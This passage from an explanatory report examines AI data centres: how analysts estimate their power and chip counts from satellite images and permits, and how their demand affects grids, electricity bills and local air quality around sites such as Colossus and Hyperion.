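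The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the units also remove, so their capacity is somewhat more than the IT power. Peak PUE is the site's PUE at full capacity, which is slightly higher than the yearly average because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Without better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very large data centres efficiently, and 1.4 for others.

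One of Google's Omaha buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The model puts the capacity of the seven towers at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW each.
2. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the cooling overhead is between 1 and 1.2. Taking 1.1 as an assumed value gives an IT power of 210.5 / 1.1 = 191 MW.
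3. Multiplying by 1.2 gives a total power of about 230 MW.

The first step can be checked against a permit for the site, which lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry usually counts three gallons a minute as 4,396 watts of cooling, so the towers can provide 211.7 MW. The model's estimate, based on the size and number of the fans, was within 1% of that.

The other steps are much less accurate. Epoch AI lists each Omaha building at 79 MW of IT power, well under half of what the formula gives, and does not explain the difference on its page for the site. Google may have installed spare towers so that it can shut some down for maintenance, or some of the cooling may serve computers without AI chips, which Epoch AI does not count in its database. An accurate estimate of cooling capacity is therefore not necessarily an accurate estimate of IT power, and applying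 the formula to this building without other evidence would greatly overestimate its IT power.

A more reliable estimate is possible when the number and type of chips are known:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power includes a chip's share of the processors, memory and networking in the same machine. The factor of 1.14 covers the computing hardware outside those servers. Epoch AI based it on expert advice and an Nvidia reference design.

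Colossus 2 is a good example because its owner's stock-market filing gives chip counts. The latest expansion added at least 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and over 400 MW, or about 1.8 kW per chip. Epoch AI estimates that servers across the whole site use about 830 MW, or 1.9 kW for each of its roughly 440,000 chips. The site's listed IT power, 946 MW, is that figure multiplied by 1.14. The cooling equipment would support about 850 MW, and the gas turbines supplying the site about 900 MW. The estimates from chips, cooling equipment and turbines therefore agree to within about 10%.

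Epoch AI also uses the chip count to calculate computing capacity in H100-equivalents. It multiplies the number of chips by the most 8-bit operations each can do per second, then divides by the H100's maximum of 1.979 × 10^15, which is about twice its maximum for 16-bit operations. Each chip at Colossus 2 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so 440,000 of them are equivalent to 1.1 million H100s.

Outsiders don't know the chip count at most sites, so analysts estimate power from cooling, and then chips from power. They guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying one quarter before the building opened. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, they would assume a mix of two recent generations of Google's TPU. They then divide the building's IT power by the power of one chip multiplied by an overhead factor, which is 1.74 for non-Nvidia chips. A building with 79 MW of IT power would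 hold about 45,000 chips if each one used 1 kW (an assumed value), and about 90,000 if each used half that.

Permits provide another check, and they often describe buildings that do not exist yet. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit that lists the number and power of its generators. Backup generators can often run the whole site, but Epoch AI warns that some sites, increasingly including the largest, have far less backup capacity. Applications for gas turbines may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings. Local rules on publishing these documents differ, and outside the United States the documents may not be online at all.

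Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building at Stargate Abilene, based on company statements, substations, turbines, cooling units and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy, which gives a little under 1.2 GW for all eight planned buildings.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI has been able to compare its cooling estimates with a known cooling capacity in only two cases, and both estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, the estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. These results probably make the model look better than it is, because the largest error was greater before the analysts adjusted the model using the same reference data. A further analysis gave the group's margin of error for IT power, which is a factor of 1.4. If the estimate is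 500 MW, the true value should be between about 360 and 700 MW four times out of five.

Based on product specifications, the errors could be even larger. The same cooling unit can remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, and a still image does not show how fast the fans are turning.

Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can be worse. When the analysts first studied Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they took its cooling units for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW for a single building. They considered that unrealistic for a building of its size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the same area of fans. Their current estimate is 369 MW of IT power. A similar mistake that only doubled the estimate might have seemed plausible and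 gone into the database.

The method also fails where the cooling equipment is hidden. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, so the analysts rely on other evidence. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly. Until then, anyone who wanted to hide a site could presumably copy the design, at least for a building of moderate power.

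### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists tested a more modest use of satellite images, checking whether a company has built what it claims. Its example was a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, which builds more data centres than any other company in the Middle East and North Africa, announced in October 2024 that the site would have 20 halls of 5 MW each.

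The first announcement was accurate. Khazna said on 15 October that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line across the soil. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the start of a road.

In a press release on 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and a large area of bare ground at the eastern end. The builders could hardly have finished the steel structures in the next 18 days, because images from 28 May and 10 June show them still covering the foundations with what were probably concrete slabs. On 22 August, four months after the announcement, the steel frame was still not quite complete. The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but considers it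 more likely that the company overstated its progress.

Khazna also changed its schedule. It first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after work began. In April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for an initial phase. That is 26 months after the groundbreaking, within the 18 to 30 months the study gives as normal for a data centre. A reader with free satellite images and that range could have doubted the original date from the start.

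The study's other example is Colossus 1 in Memphis, a finished site where an analyst can identify many features. The main hall stands out for its size and white roof. Around it are gas turbines with round exhaust stacks, rows of backup generators, a car park and three substations. Unusually, the site has both cooling towers, which have a few large fans each, and air-cooled chillers, which have many small ones. Photographs taken from an aeroplane, in which people could count the turbines, played a part in the local dispute over the site's permits.

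Two of the substations appear on an annotated map from the city's utility, with capacities of 8 and 150 MW. The third looks about as large as the 150 MW one, so the study inferred that it had about the same capacity. The utility's statement in May 2025 that it was building a substation to supply another 150 MW supports this. The cooling equipment gave a less precise estimate, between about 200 and 500 MW. The announced figure of 300 MW falls within that range, but so would almost any figure the company was likely to give.

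The study was written by someone who had worked on Epoch AI's annotated images as a research fellow, so the Colossus example is more a demonstration of the group's approach than an independent test of it. The Ajman comparison is stronger evidence that satellite images can show a company's claim to be inaccurate, because it needed only dated pictures and a press release, not Epoch AI's model.

### Which chips are under the roof?

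Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who have studied the data-centre industry and how governments might regulate computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a data centre has, what type they are or how much power it uses. The study's response is that although images cannot show hardware indoors, they can still confirm what a company has built, show how construction is progressing and support broad estimates of capacity.

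Later work has answered much of the objection about power. Estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, which is accurate enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a gigawatt one, and they are more reliable when permits or turbines confirm them. However, they show how much power a site could use rather than how much it is using, because a half-empty building has the same cooling units as a full one.

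Satellite images still don't reveal which type of chip a site uses, so estimates that rely on chip type may need large corrections. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the group had assumed that a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China, held about 100,700 Ascend 910C chips, one of Huawei's own designs. In November 2026, it changed this to a mix of three Ascend types and 83,600 of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market.

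| Huawei Wuhu | Before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| IT power (MW) | 199 | 197 |
| Number of chips | 100,700 | 172,800 |
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 97,000 | 53,000 |

The estimated number of chips rose by 72% and the estimated computing capacity fell by 45%, while the estimated power hardly changed. Anyone looking at the cooling units would have had no reason to revise these estimates.

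Epoch AI estimates that each of Google's five Omaha buildings has 79 MW of IT power, but the last is expected to have ten times the computing capacity of the first because Google will probably fill it with much newer chips. If Google replaced the chips in Building 1 with those it plans for Building 5, the building's computing capacity could rise tenfold with little visible change outside, provided the existing power and cooling could support the new hardware.

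The Federation of American Scientists suggests that in images taken before a building has a roof, the layout of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. The number of rows gives an idea of how many machines will fit, but does not identify them.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) are more sceptical in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, and recommend that governments track chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. That advice is sound for small sites and for anyone who needs an exact chip count. But their view seems too pessimistic for campuses the size of Colossus 2 or Abilene, because few other businesses need hundreds of megawatts of cooling beside a windowless hall, and permits and news reports usually resolve any remaining doubt.

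Finding out who uses a site is even harder. AI companies rent much of their computing capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, often on secret terms. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Satellite images would not show which company was using the chips.

### What heat adds

Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so it can show which equipment is hot, even at night. That could help show how much of the equipment is in use, which can't be determined by counting cooling units.

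Free thermal images exist, but they are coarse. Researchers used the thermal sensor on the Landsat 8 satellite to examine QTS Atlanta 1, a data centre in Atlanta, in work published by HAQAST (2025), a NASA-supported team that studies health and air quality. Each pixel from the sensor covers an area about 100 metres on a side. The main hall of Colossus 1 would fill fewer than eight pixels, which might be enough to show that the building is warmer than its surroundings but not to pick out individual cooling units.

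A British company, SatVu, sells much sharper thermal images, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released an image of a very large bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas. According to the company's statement, quoted in Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the image shows which substations and cooling systems are under load. If so, an analyst could tell a working part of a site from an idle one, which is impossible with most ordinary images. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports growing interest from investors, who could use such images to learn when a new site starts up.

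SatVu presented the image as showing activity in near real time, but it was about two years old. It came from the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, whose camera had since failed. ESA's *About HotSat-1* gives the satellite's working life as June to December 2023. When the image came out, the company had no satellite in orbit that could take another.

Its successor, HotSat-2, went into orbit on 30 March 2026. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* describes images released that May of facilities in Cuba, India and Australia, including one that, according to SatVu, shows the Jamnagar refinery in India working at reduced capacity. An analyst would want to make a similar distinction between busy and quiet data centres. The Federation of American Scientists expects the heat from roofs, chillers and substations to be visible at this resolution, but leaves testing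 this on working AI sites to future research. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones at some sites to help judge whether a building is running.

Estimating a site's power use from a thermal image would be harder than telling a hot chiller from a cold one. A roof's temperature also depends on sun, wind and its material, and a cooling tower sheds much of its heat by evaporating water, which leaves its surfaces cooler than the amount of heat would suggest. An image covers only a moment, so a site that was idle when the satellite passed might have been busy an hour earlier. Even a perfect heat measurement would not identify the work the chips were doing. The chips in Rockdale were mining bitcoin, and AI chips using the same power would give off just as much heat.

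## What does their demand for power do to grids and electricity bills?

Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1,037 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the whole site could draw about 1.24 GW. Running at that level all year, it would use 10.9 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), roughly 0.26% of the 4,200 TWh or so that the United States uses annually. At the usual 60 to 80% of capacity, it would use 6.5 to 8.7 TWh.

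A quarter of a percent is a small share of a country's electricity use, but it is an enormous amount for one customer of a utility. The difficulties come mostly from many such customers arriving in the same places, and from how abruptly their demand can change.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency had earlier estimated their 2024 use at 415 TWh, about 1.5% of world consumption, which puts 2025 at roughly 485 TWh. The extra 70 TWh was about a twelfth of the growth in world demand that year. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main causes of growth, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*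 (2026).

AI is the fastest-growing part of data centres' electricity use. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, according to an International Energy Agency figure reported by Enlit, a trade publication. The agency expects the consumption of all data centres to double by 2030 and AI's to triple, according to Modern Power Systems.

Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in the US than they do worldwide. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centres use about 4.5% of US electricity now and will use 9.5–15% by 2030, with a best estimate of 11.8%. The laboratory expects them to cause more than 40% of the growth in US electricity demand over the next five years. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the utility-funded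 Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), projects a slightly wider range of 9–17% by 2030, up from 4–5%.

The scenarios in that range differ in how many planned sites companies finish. The 9% scenario assumes that most sites now under construction open by 2030, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning (EPRI, 2026). The middle scenario, 13%, adds the rest of the sites under construction, three quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those at an early stage. The whole range is 60% higher than in EPRI's 2024 scenarios, a bigger difference than the one between the current low and middle scenarios.

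Most of this electricity does not go to AI. EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15 to 25% of what American data centres use, according to ENGIE Resources' *Data Center Forecasts Continue to Rise* (2026). If data centres use 4 or 5% of US electricity, AI's share would be between 0.6 and 1.25%, so attributing the full 4 or 5% to AI overstates its share at least fourfold. All of these figures for current use are estimates.

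### Paying for the busiest hours

A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment, so it needs enough power plants for the few hours a year when demand is highest. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, expects these peaks to rise steeply over the next ten years. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* puts the increase at more than 224 GW in summer and about 245 GW in winter, much of it from data centres.

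Total US generating capacity grew by 41 GW in 2024. At that pace the country would add 224 GW in five and a half years, but much of the new capacity is solar, which produces nothing before dawn on a winter morning, when heating demand is high. EPRI warns against treating companies' stated capacity as a forecast of near-term peak demand, because data centres fill up gradually and some will generate their own power or cut back when asked.

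The effect on grids and bills is clearest in the region served by PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. The region includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners bid for fixed payments to have their plants available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. Utilities pass the cost of these payments on to their customers.

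| Year of supply (June to May) | Price per MW per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $29 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $270 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333 | $16.4 billion |

The last two prices are the maximum that PJM's rules allowed. Without the cap, the price for 2027/28 would have been about $530. Even at the capped price, the auction for that year, held in December 2025, ended 6.6 GW short of PJM's reliability target, a gap equivalent to the demand of more than five sites the size of New Carlisle. PJM had raised its forecast of peak demand by about 5,250 MW since the previous auction, and data centres accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase.

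A household assumed to use 3 kW at peak times would cost its supplier about $32 a year at the first price and $365 at the last, a rise of nearly $28 a month. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $23.1 billion, about half the cost of the last three auctions, to data centres. It calculated this by removing their demand and keeping everything else the same. Prices also rose because old plants closed and PJM began giving gas plants less credit for reliability after many failed in a winter storm in 2022. Some of the data centres in the calculation did not exist yet, so customers are partly paying for forecast demand.

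### Thousands of chips in step

Training causes a different problem, because the chips in a run all compute together and then all wait together for data. During the wait, an Nvidia H100 uses about 80% less power, and the drop takes milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) works out the effect on a large run:

1. An H100 uses 700 W at full power and about 100 W when idle, a difference of 600 W.
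2. Power supplies lose about a tenth of the electricity on its way to the chip, so the grid sees a change of 600 / 0.9 = 667 W.
3. If 100,000 chips do this at the same moment, demand changes by 66.7 MW.

Sites such as Colossus 2 have more than four times as many chips, and each chip uses more power. If all the chips worked on a single run with nothing to smooth their demand, the site's demand could swing by hundreds of megawatts.

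The rhythm of the swings matters as well as their size. A child on a swing goes higher if someone pushes at the right moment each time, and parts of a power grid also have natural rhythms at which small, regular pushes build up. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, measured the power use of a real training job. Most of the variation repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. They compare this with the frequencies at which grid equipment resonates:

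| Repeats per second | What can resonate |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Distant parts of the grid joined by long power lines |
| 1 to 2.5 | Generators in the same plant, or in plants close together |
| 7 to more than 100 | The shafts that connect a turbine's stages to its generator |

The Microsoft benchmark with a 1.27-second training cycle would fall in the first row, at about 0.8 repeats a second. Grids have had trouble at such low frequencies before. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida, with power swings of around 200 MW, set off oscillations that stopped only when operators took it out of service. The oscillations did no serious harm, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could cause larger power swings than the generating unit did.

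They also warn that swings could crack turbine shafts. Their measurements support this less well, because most of the variation repeated fewer than 3 times a second and shafts respond at 7 or more. But data centres can cause faster oscillations without any training. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes one that repeated nearly 15 times a second for about two hours. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, recorded it in an area full of data centres. The owner of one site confirmed that the cause was its uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that keep computers running when the grid fails. Dominion also recorded a slower pattern, repeating 0.4 times a second, that came from the computers' work. Engineers at first mistook it for an unstable grid.

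So far, swings in the sites' power demand appear to have mainly damaged their own equipment. Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen people in the power and data-centre industries for *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*. One told her that gas turbines at Colossus in Memphis had developed cracks, and that the site had installed batteries to reduce the strain. Others described broken cranks on small gas engines, and batteries that needed replacing after months or even weeks. A person who finances data centres said some were running only about 80% of the time, though investors had assumed they would run continuously. Many of these accounts are anonymous, and several of the people she names sell equipment that would solve the problem. But the pattern is physically plausible, because a swing of 67 MW is less than 0.1% of PJM's demand on a summer morning but more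 than a fifth of the output of a 300 MW plant supplying one site by itself.

Companies can smooth the swings with software that gives the chips dummy calculations to do while they wait, though this uses extra electricity. Choukse and colleagues built a system that slowed training by less than 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's version, which runs on a 150 MW cluster of 83,000 GPUs. It can make each chip use nearly 800 W on dummy work, backs off when real work needs the chip, and reduces speed by less than 3%. The training pulses disappeared from the cluster's power readings.

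Nvidia's newer chips can instead keep their power draw above a set minimum. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power, training used 10.5% more energy. Even with that setting, power could vary between 90% and 110% of the rating, because the chips can briefly exceed it by 10%. A data centre would need further measures if its utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW.

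Batteries or capacitors in the racks waste much less energy, since they charge when the chips are idle and discharge when the chips are working. *EasyRider* proposes such a rack power supply, which spreads a sudden 80% drop in power over tens of seconds. But storage is expensive, and slower changes require more of it. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using storage for the repeated swings and the chips' own controls for the start and end of a run, when power rises or falls for longer.

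### Gigawatts that disappear at once

At 7:56 on the morning of 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt power line out of service in northern Virginia. The grid's protective equipment isolated the fault correctly, but data centres across the area detected the disturbance and switched to their backup generators. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, 2,970 MW of demand initially left the grid. The sudden loss raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand in PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW.

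Losing customers can be as dangerous for a grid as losing power plants. When demand suddenly drops, generators speed up, which raises the frequency of the current above its normal 60 cycles a second, and high voltage can damage equipment or make more of it disconnect. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when the standard allows thirty. In August PJM reported no significant effects on reliability, but by November, when it was asking for new rules, it was calling such events a serious threat to the grid. Both descriptions are fair, because the operators coped easily but the loss was two and a half times as large as any before it.

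*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, PJM's presentation on the incident (Wharton, 2026), gives the likely cause as poor ride-through, which is the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Each owner has good reason to make its equipment sensitive, because chips are expensive and backup power is ready. This becomes a problem when dozens of neighbouring sites with similar settings react to the same fault.

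The settings mattered in an earlier event, on 10 July 2024, when a line in the same region short-circuited six times in quick succession, each time for no more than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data centres disconnected. POWER Magazine reports that no utility equipment cut them off, and that about 1,260 MW of the loss came at the third voltage dip and lasted for hours. Some backup systems are set to count disturbances and, after three within a minute, switch to generators until someone reconnects them by hand. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warned grid operators to expect such losses during ordinary faults. A similar loss of another 1,500 MW followed in February 2025.

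The next event could be much larger. PJM now has about 10 GW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. The loss in July equalled about 38% of the present total. The same share of 40 GW would be about 15 GW, although a single fault is unlikely to affect sites in every state at once.

Grid planners are not well prepared. According to Malik, NERC examined the models that utilities use to predict the behaviour of more than 33 GW of data centres, and found about three quarters of the models inadequate. In May 2026 it issued its highest level of alert. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven actions for grid companies, including collecting each site's backup settings, testing sites before they open, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with site operators.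 Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the advice, and the alert did not bind the data centres.

### Who pays for Hyperion's gas plants?

In Louisiana, costs reach households through state-regulated rates rather than PJM's auctions. The utility Entergy owns most of the power plants and lines in its area, and the state's Public Service Commission decides which costs it may recover from customers. In August 2025 the commission allowed Entergy to build three gas plants for Hyperion, totalling about 2,260 MW, at an estimated cost of $3.2 billion.

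Meta has agreed to pay for the plants, but its contract with Entergy lasts 15 years, and a gas plant normally runs for 30 or more. If Entergy spreads the cost evenly over 30 years, about $1.6 billion will still be unpaid when the contract ends. Entergy has around 1.1 million customers in Louisiana, so that would come to about $1,450 each if Meta left and nobody else needed the plants. This is close to the worst case, since Meta could renew its contract, and Entergy could sell the power to new customers or close older plants sooner. But customers bear the risk, and they are already due to pay for a $550 million transmission line for the project.

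Meta has also kept its commitment to the buildings flexible. It leases Hyperion from a joint venture with Blue Owl, an investment firm, for an initial four years, which it can extend. If it leaves within the first 16 years, it may have to compensate the investors under a guarantee. Leaving would not end the power contract, but the lease shows that Meta wanted to be able to reconsider long before the gas plants wear out.

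The three plants would supply about a third of the 6 to 7.5 GW that the expanded site is likely to need, so the terms on which Entergy provides the rest will matter more to its customers than the 2025 decision.

### Do data centres raise bills?

More demand can also make electricity cheaper. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and its customers use 10 TWh, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover the network. A data centre that uses another 2 TWh and needs no new equipment would reduce this charge to 8.3 cents for everyone. If serving the data centre costs the utility an extra $200 million a year, the charge goes back to 10 cents, and any cost beyond that makes other customers worse off.

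There is evidence that this saving has been real. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared US states between 2019 and 2024 and found that inflation-adjusted prices tended to rise less where demand grew faster. They attributed much of the increase elsewhere to storms, wildfires, the price of gas and the replacement of old equipment. This is good evidence against blaming data centres for the general rise in American bills, but weaker evidence about the future, because many grids still had spare capacity in those years and the data end before PJM's higher auction prices reached customers in June 2025. Cheap electricity also attracts data centres, so some of the same pattern would appear even if they did nothing to lower prices.

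In 2024 Virginia's legislative audit commission concluded that data centres were paying their fair share of costs under existing rates. It also calculated that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because the utility would have to build so much infrastructure. *Win-Win Watts*, a January 2026 study by EPRI, examines when new demand can lower prices (EPRI 2026).

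Data centres therefore raise bills in some places but not in others. Where a grid has spare capacity and a new data centre pays its own connection costs, other customers should benefit. In PJM, where supply is short and every household's supplier pays the auction price, data centres have almost certainly made electricity more expensive, even if the market monitor's figure of $23.1 billion is too high.

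### Flexible sites, special tariffs and federal rules

A data centre that can reduce its demand when the grid is busiest needs fewer new power plants. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new demand without new plants if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly consumption, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power. The estimate does not account for whether local power lines could carry the electricity, which may be the tighter limit in places such as northern Virginia.

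Meta's figures suggest that data centres could cut back on power without losing much computing performance. Ardestani and colleagues projected that lowering a chip's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W would reduce its performance by only 5%, and that lowering it to 900 W would save a quarter of the power and reduce performance by 12%. Some of this saving is no longer available, because Meta already runs these chips at 1,020 W to fit more of them into the same power supply. Lowering the limit from there to 900 W would save about 12% of chip power and reduce performance by roughly 8%.

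Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a British trial in which software from the startup Emerald AI reduced a data centre's power use at peak times while protecting its most important jobs. Nvidia took part and has an interest in the trial's success, but the electricity network company National Grid and EPRI were also involved. The main obstacle to this kind of flexibility is probably money. As Ardestani and colleagues point out, chips and buildings cost far more than the electricity they use, so a few hours of high power prices give an owner little reason to reduce computing. Utilities may have more success offering faster connections to sites that agree to be flexible.

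In an emergency, grid operators can ask the Department of Energy for authority to order large customers to switch to their backup generators, Skinner reports in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*. NERC treats this as a last resort in its assessment for this winter. It expects demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions, but also finds that the supply outlook has improved.

Special tariffs address the risk that a customer will use less power than it requested, or leave. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator required large new data centres served by the utility AEP to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests to connect then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that more than half of the earlier demand was speculative. From January 2027 Dominion will apply similar terms in Virginia to customers of 25 MW or more, who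 must commit for 14 years and pay for at least 85% of the network capacity and 60% of the generating capacity they contract for. These rules would only partly have solved Hyperion's problem, because even 14 years is less than half the life of a gas plant.

Federal rules on how large customers connect to the grid are still proposals. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes the reforms that regional operators have sent to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid. PJM wants to study new data centres and new power plants together in a single year-long review. Other operators focus on flexible demand, clearer costs and rules for customers who bring their own power supply (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

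Rules to stop data centres from disconnecting are further along. On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. The draft standards cover sites of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first set of standards will not specify how large a disturbance a site must ride through, and PJM does not expect that requirement until 2027.

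PJM (2026) does not want to wait and has asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules from 16 January 2027. It says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if the data centres had followed them. New sites would have to comply before they connect. Existing sites would have until January 2028, so even if FERC agrees, the data centres that dropped off the grid in July can keep their present settings until then.

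## What do the sites do to air, water and climate?

Some owners avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, usually by burning natural gas beside the data centre. People nearby then live with the exhaust and noise of a power plant. These are the clearest environmental harms of AI data centres today, and they are concentrated in a few places. Water use is also a local problem, and it is serious mainly where a site evaporates a lot of water in a town where water is scarce. The effect on the climate is small so far, since all data centres together cause about half a percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, but it could grow with the industry.

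### Why companies burn gas on site

Large sites wait more than four years on average for a grid connection, but a gas turbine can be delivered on a trailer. The turbine burns gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins a shaft that drives a generator. A power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, supplies Colossus 2. The plant's first turbines arrived on 1 August 2025. According to Epoch AI, the data centre's first 110,000 chips were running by 19 October.

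The speed is worth a lot of money. Gaffney (2026), in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 500 MW site that waited four years for the grid would forgo $20 billion to $24 billion. Gas for the same site would cost about $160 million a year, assuming a price of $4 per million British thermal units. Turbines would still be well worth their cost even if Cleanview's figure were several times too high.

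The heat of a turbine's flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Turbines also give off fine particles, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and formaldehyde, a carcinogen. Operators can reduce nitrogen oxides by spraying purified water into the flame to cool it. Selective catalytic reduction works better. It adds ammonia to the exhaust, and a catalyst turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

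The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large new source of pollution. The permit normally requires good pollution controls. The dispute around Memphis is about whether turbines that are supposed to be temporary need this permit.

### Fifteen turbines or thirty-five?

Elon Musk's company xAI opened Colossus 1 in south-west Memphis in 2024 and brought in turbines because the grid could not supply enough power. (SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI.) In January 2025 the company asked the county health department for a permit for 15 turbines. That April the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, published aerial photographs showing 35.

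The company and local officials said that turbines on site for less than a year did not need a permit. The law centre replied that the exemption was meant for small portable engines, not for a group of turbines as powerful as a city power station. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines, with a limit of 87 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year. By then the company was removing other turbines because a new substation had begun supplying the site.

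Evidence on the air around Colossus 1 is mixed. Tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants they covered, but did not include ozone. That August, Time magazine reported that University of Tennessee researchers, using satellite data, had found a 79% rise in peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site since the data centre opened. A rise in peaks can come from a few days of high pollution, and neither study measured anyone's health.

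### The power plant in Mississippi

For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI thinks it may have done this to get faster approval. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines would count as "mobile sources" and need no air permit if they stayed on their trailers and were removed within twelve months.

The site had 18 turbines that summer and 69 a year later. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists every turbine. The state signed this settlement with the company's subsidiary MZX Tech on 30 July.

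| Arrived | Turbines | Capacity (MW) | Control of nitrogen oxides | Must stop by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 11 | 290 | Water | August 2026 |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | 14 | 231 | Catalyst | 31 December 2026 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 55 | Water | 17 December 2026 |
| March to July 2026 | 42 | 1,200 | Water | March to July 2027 |

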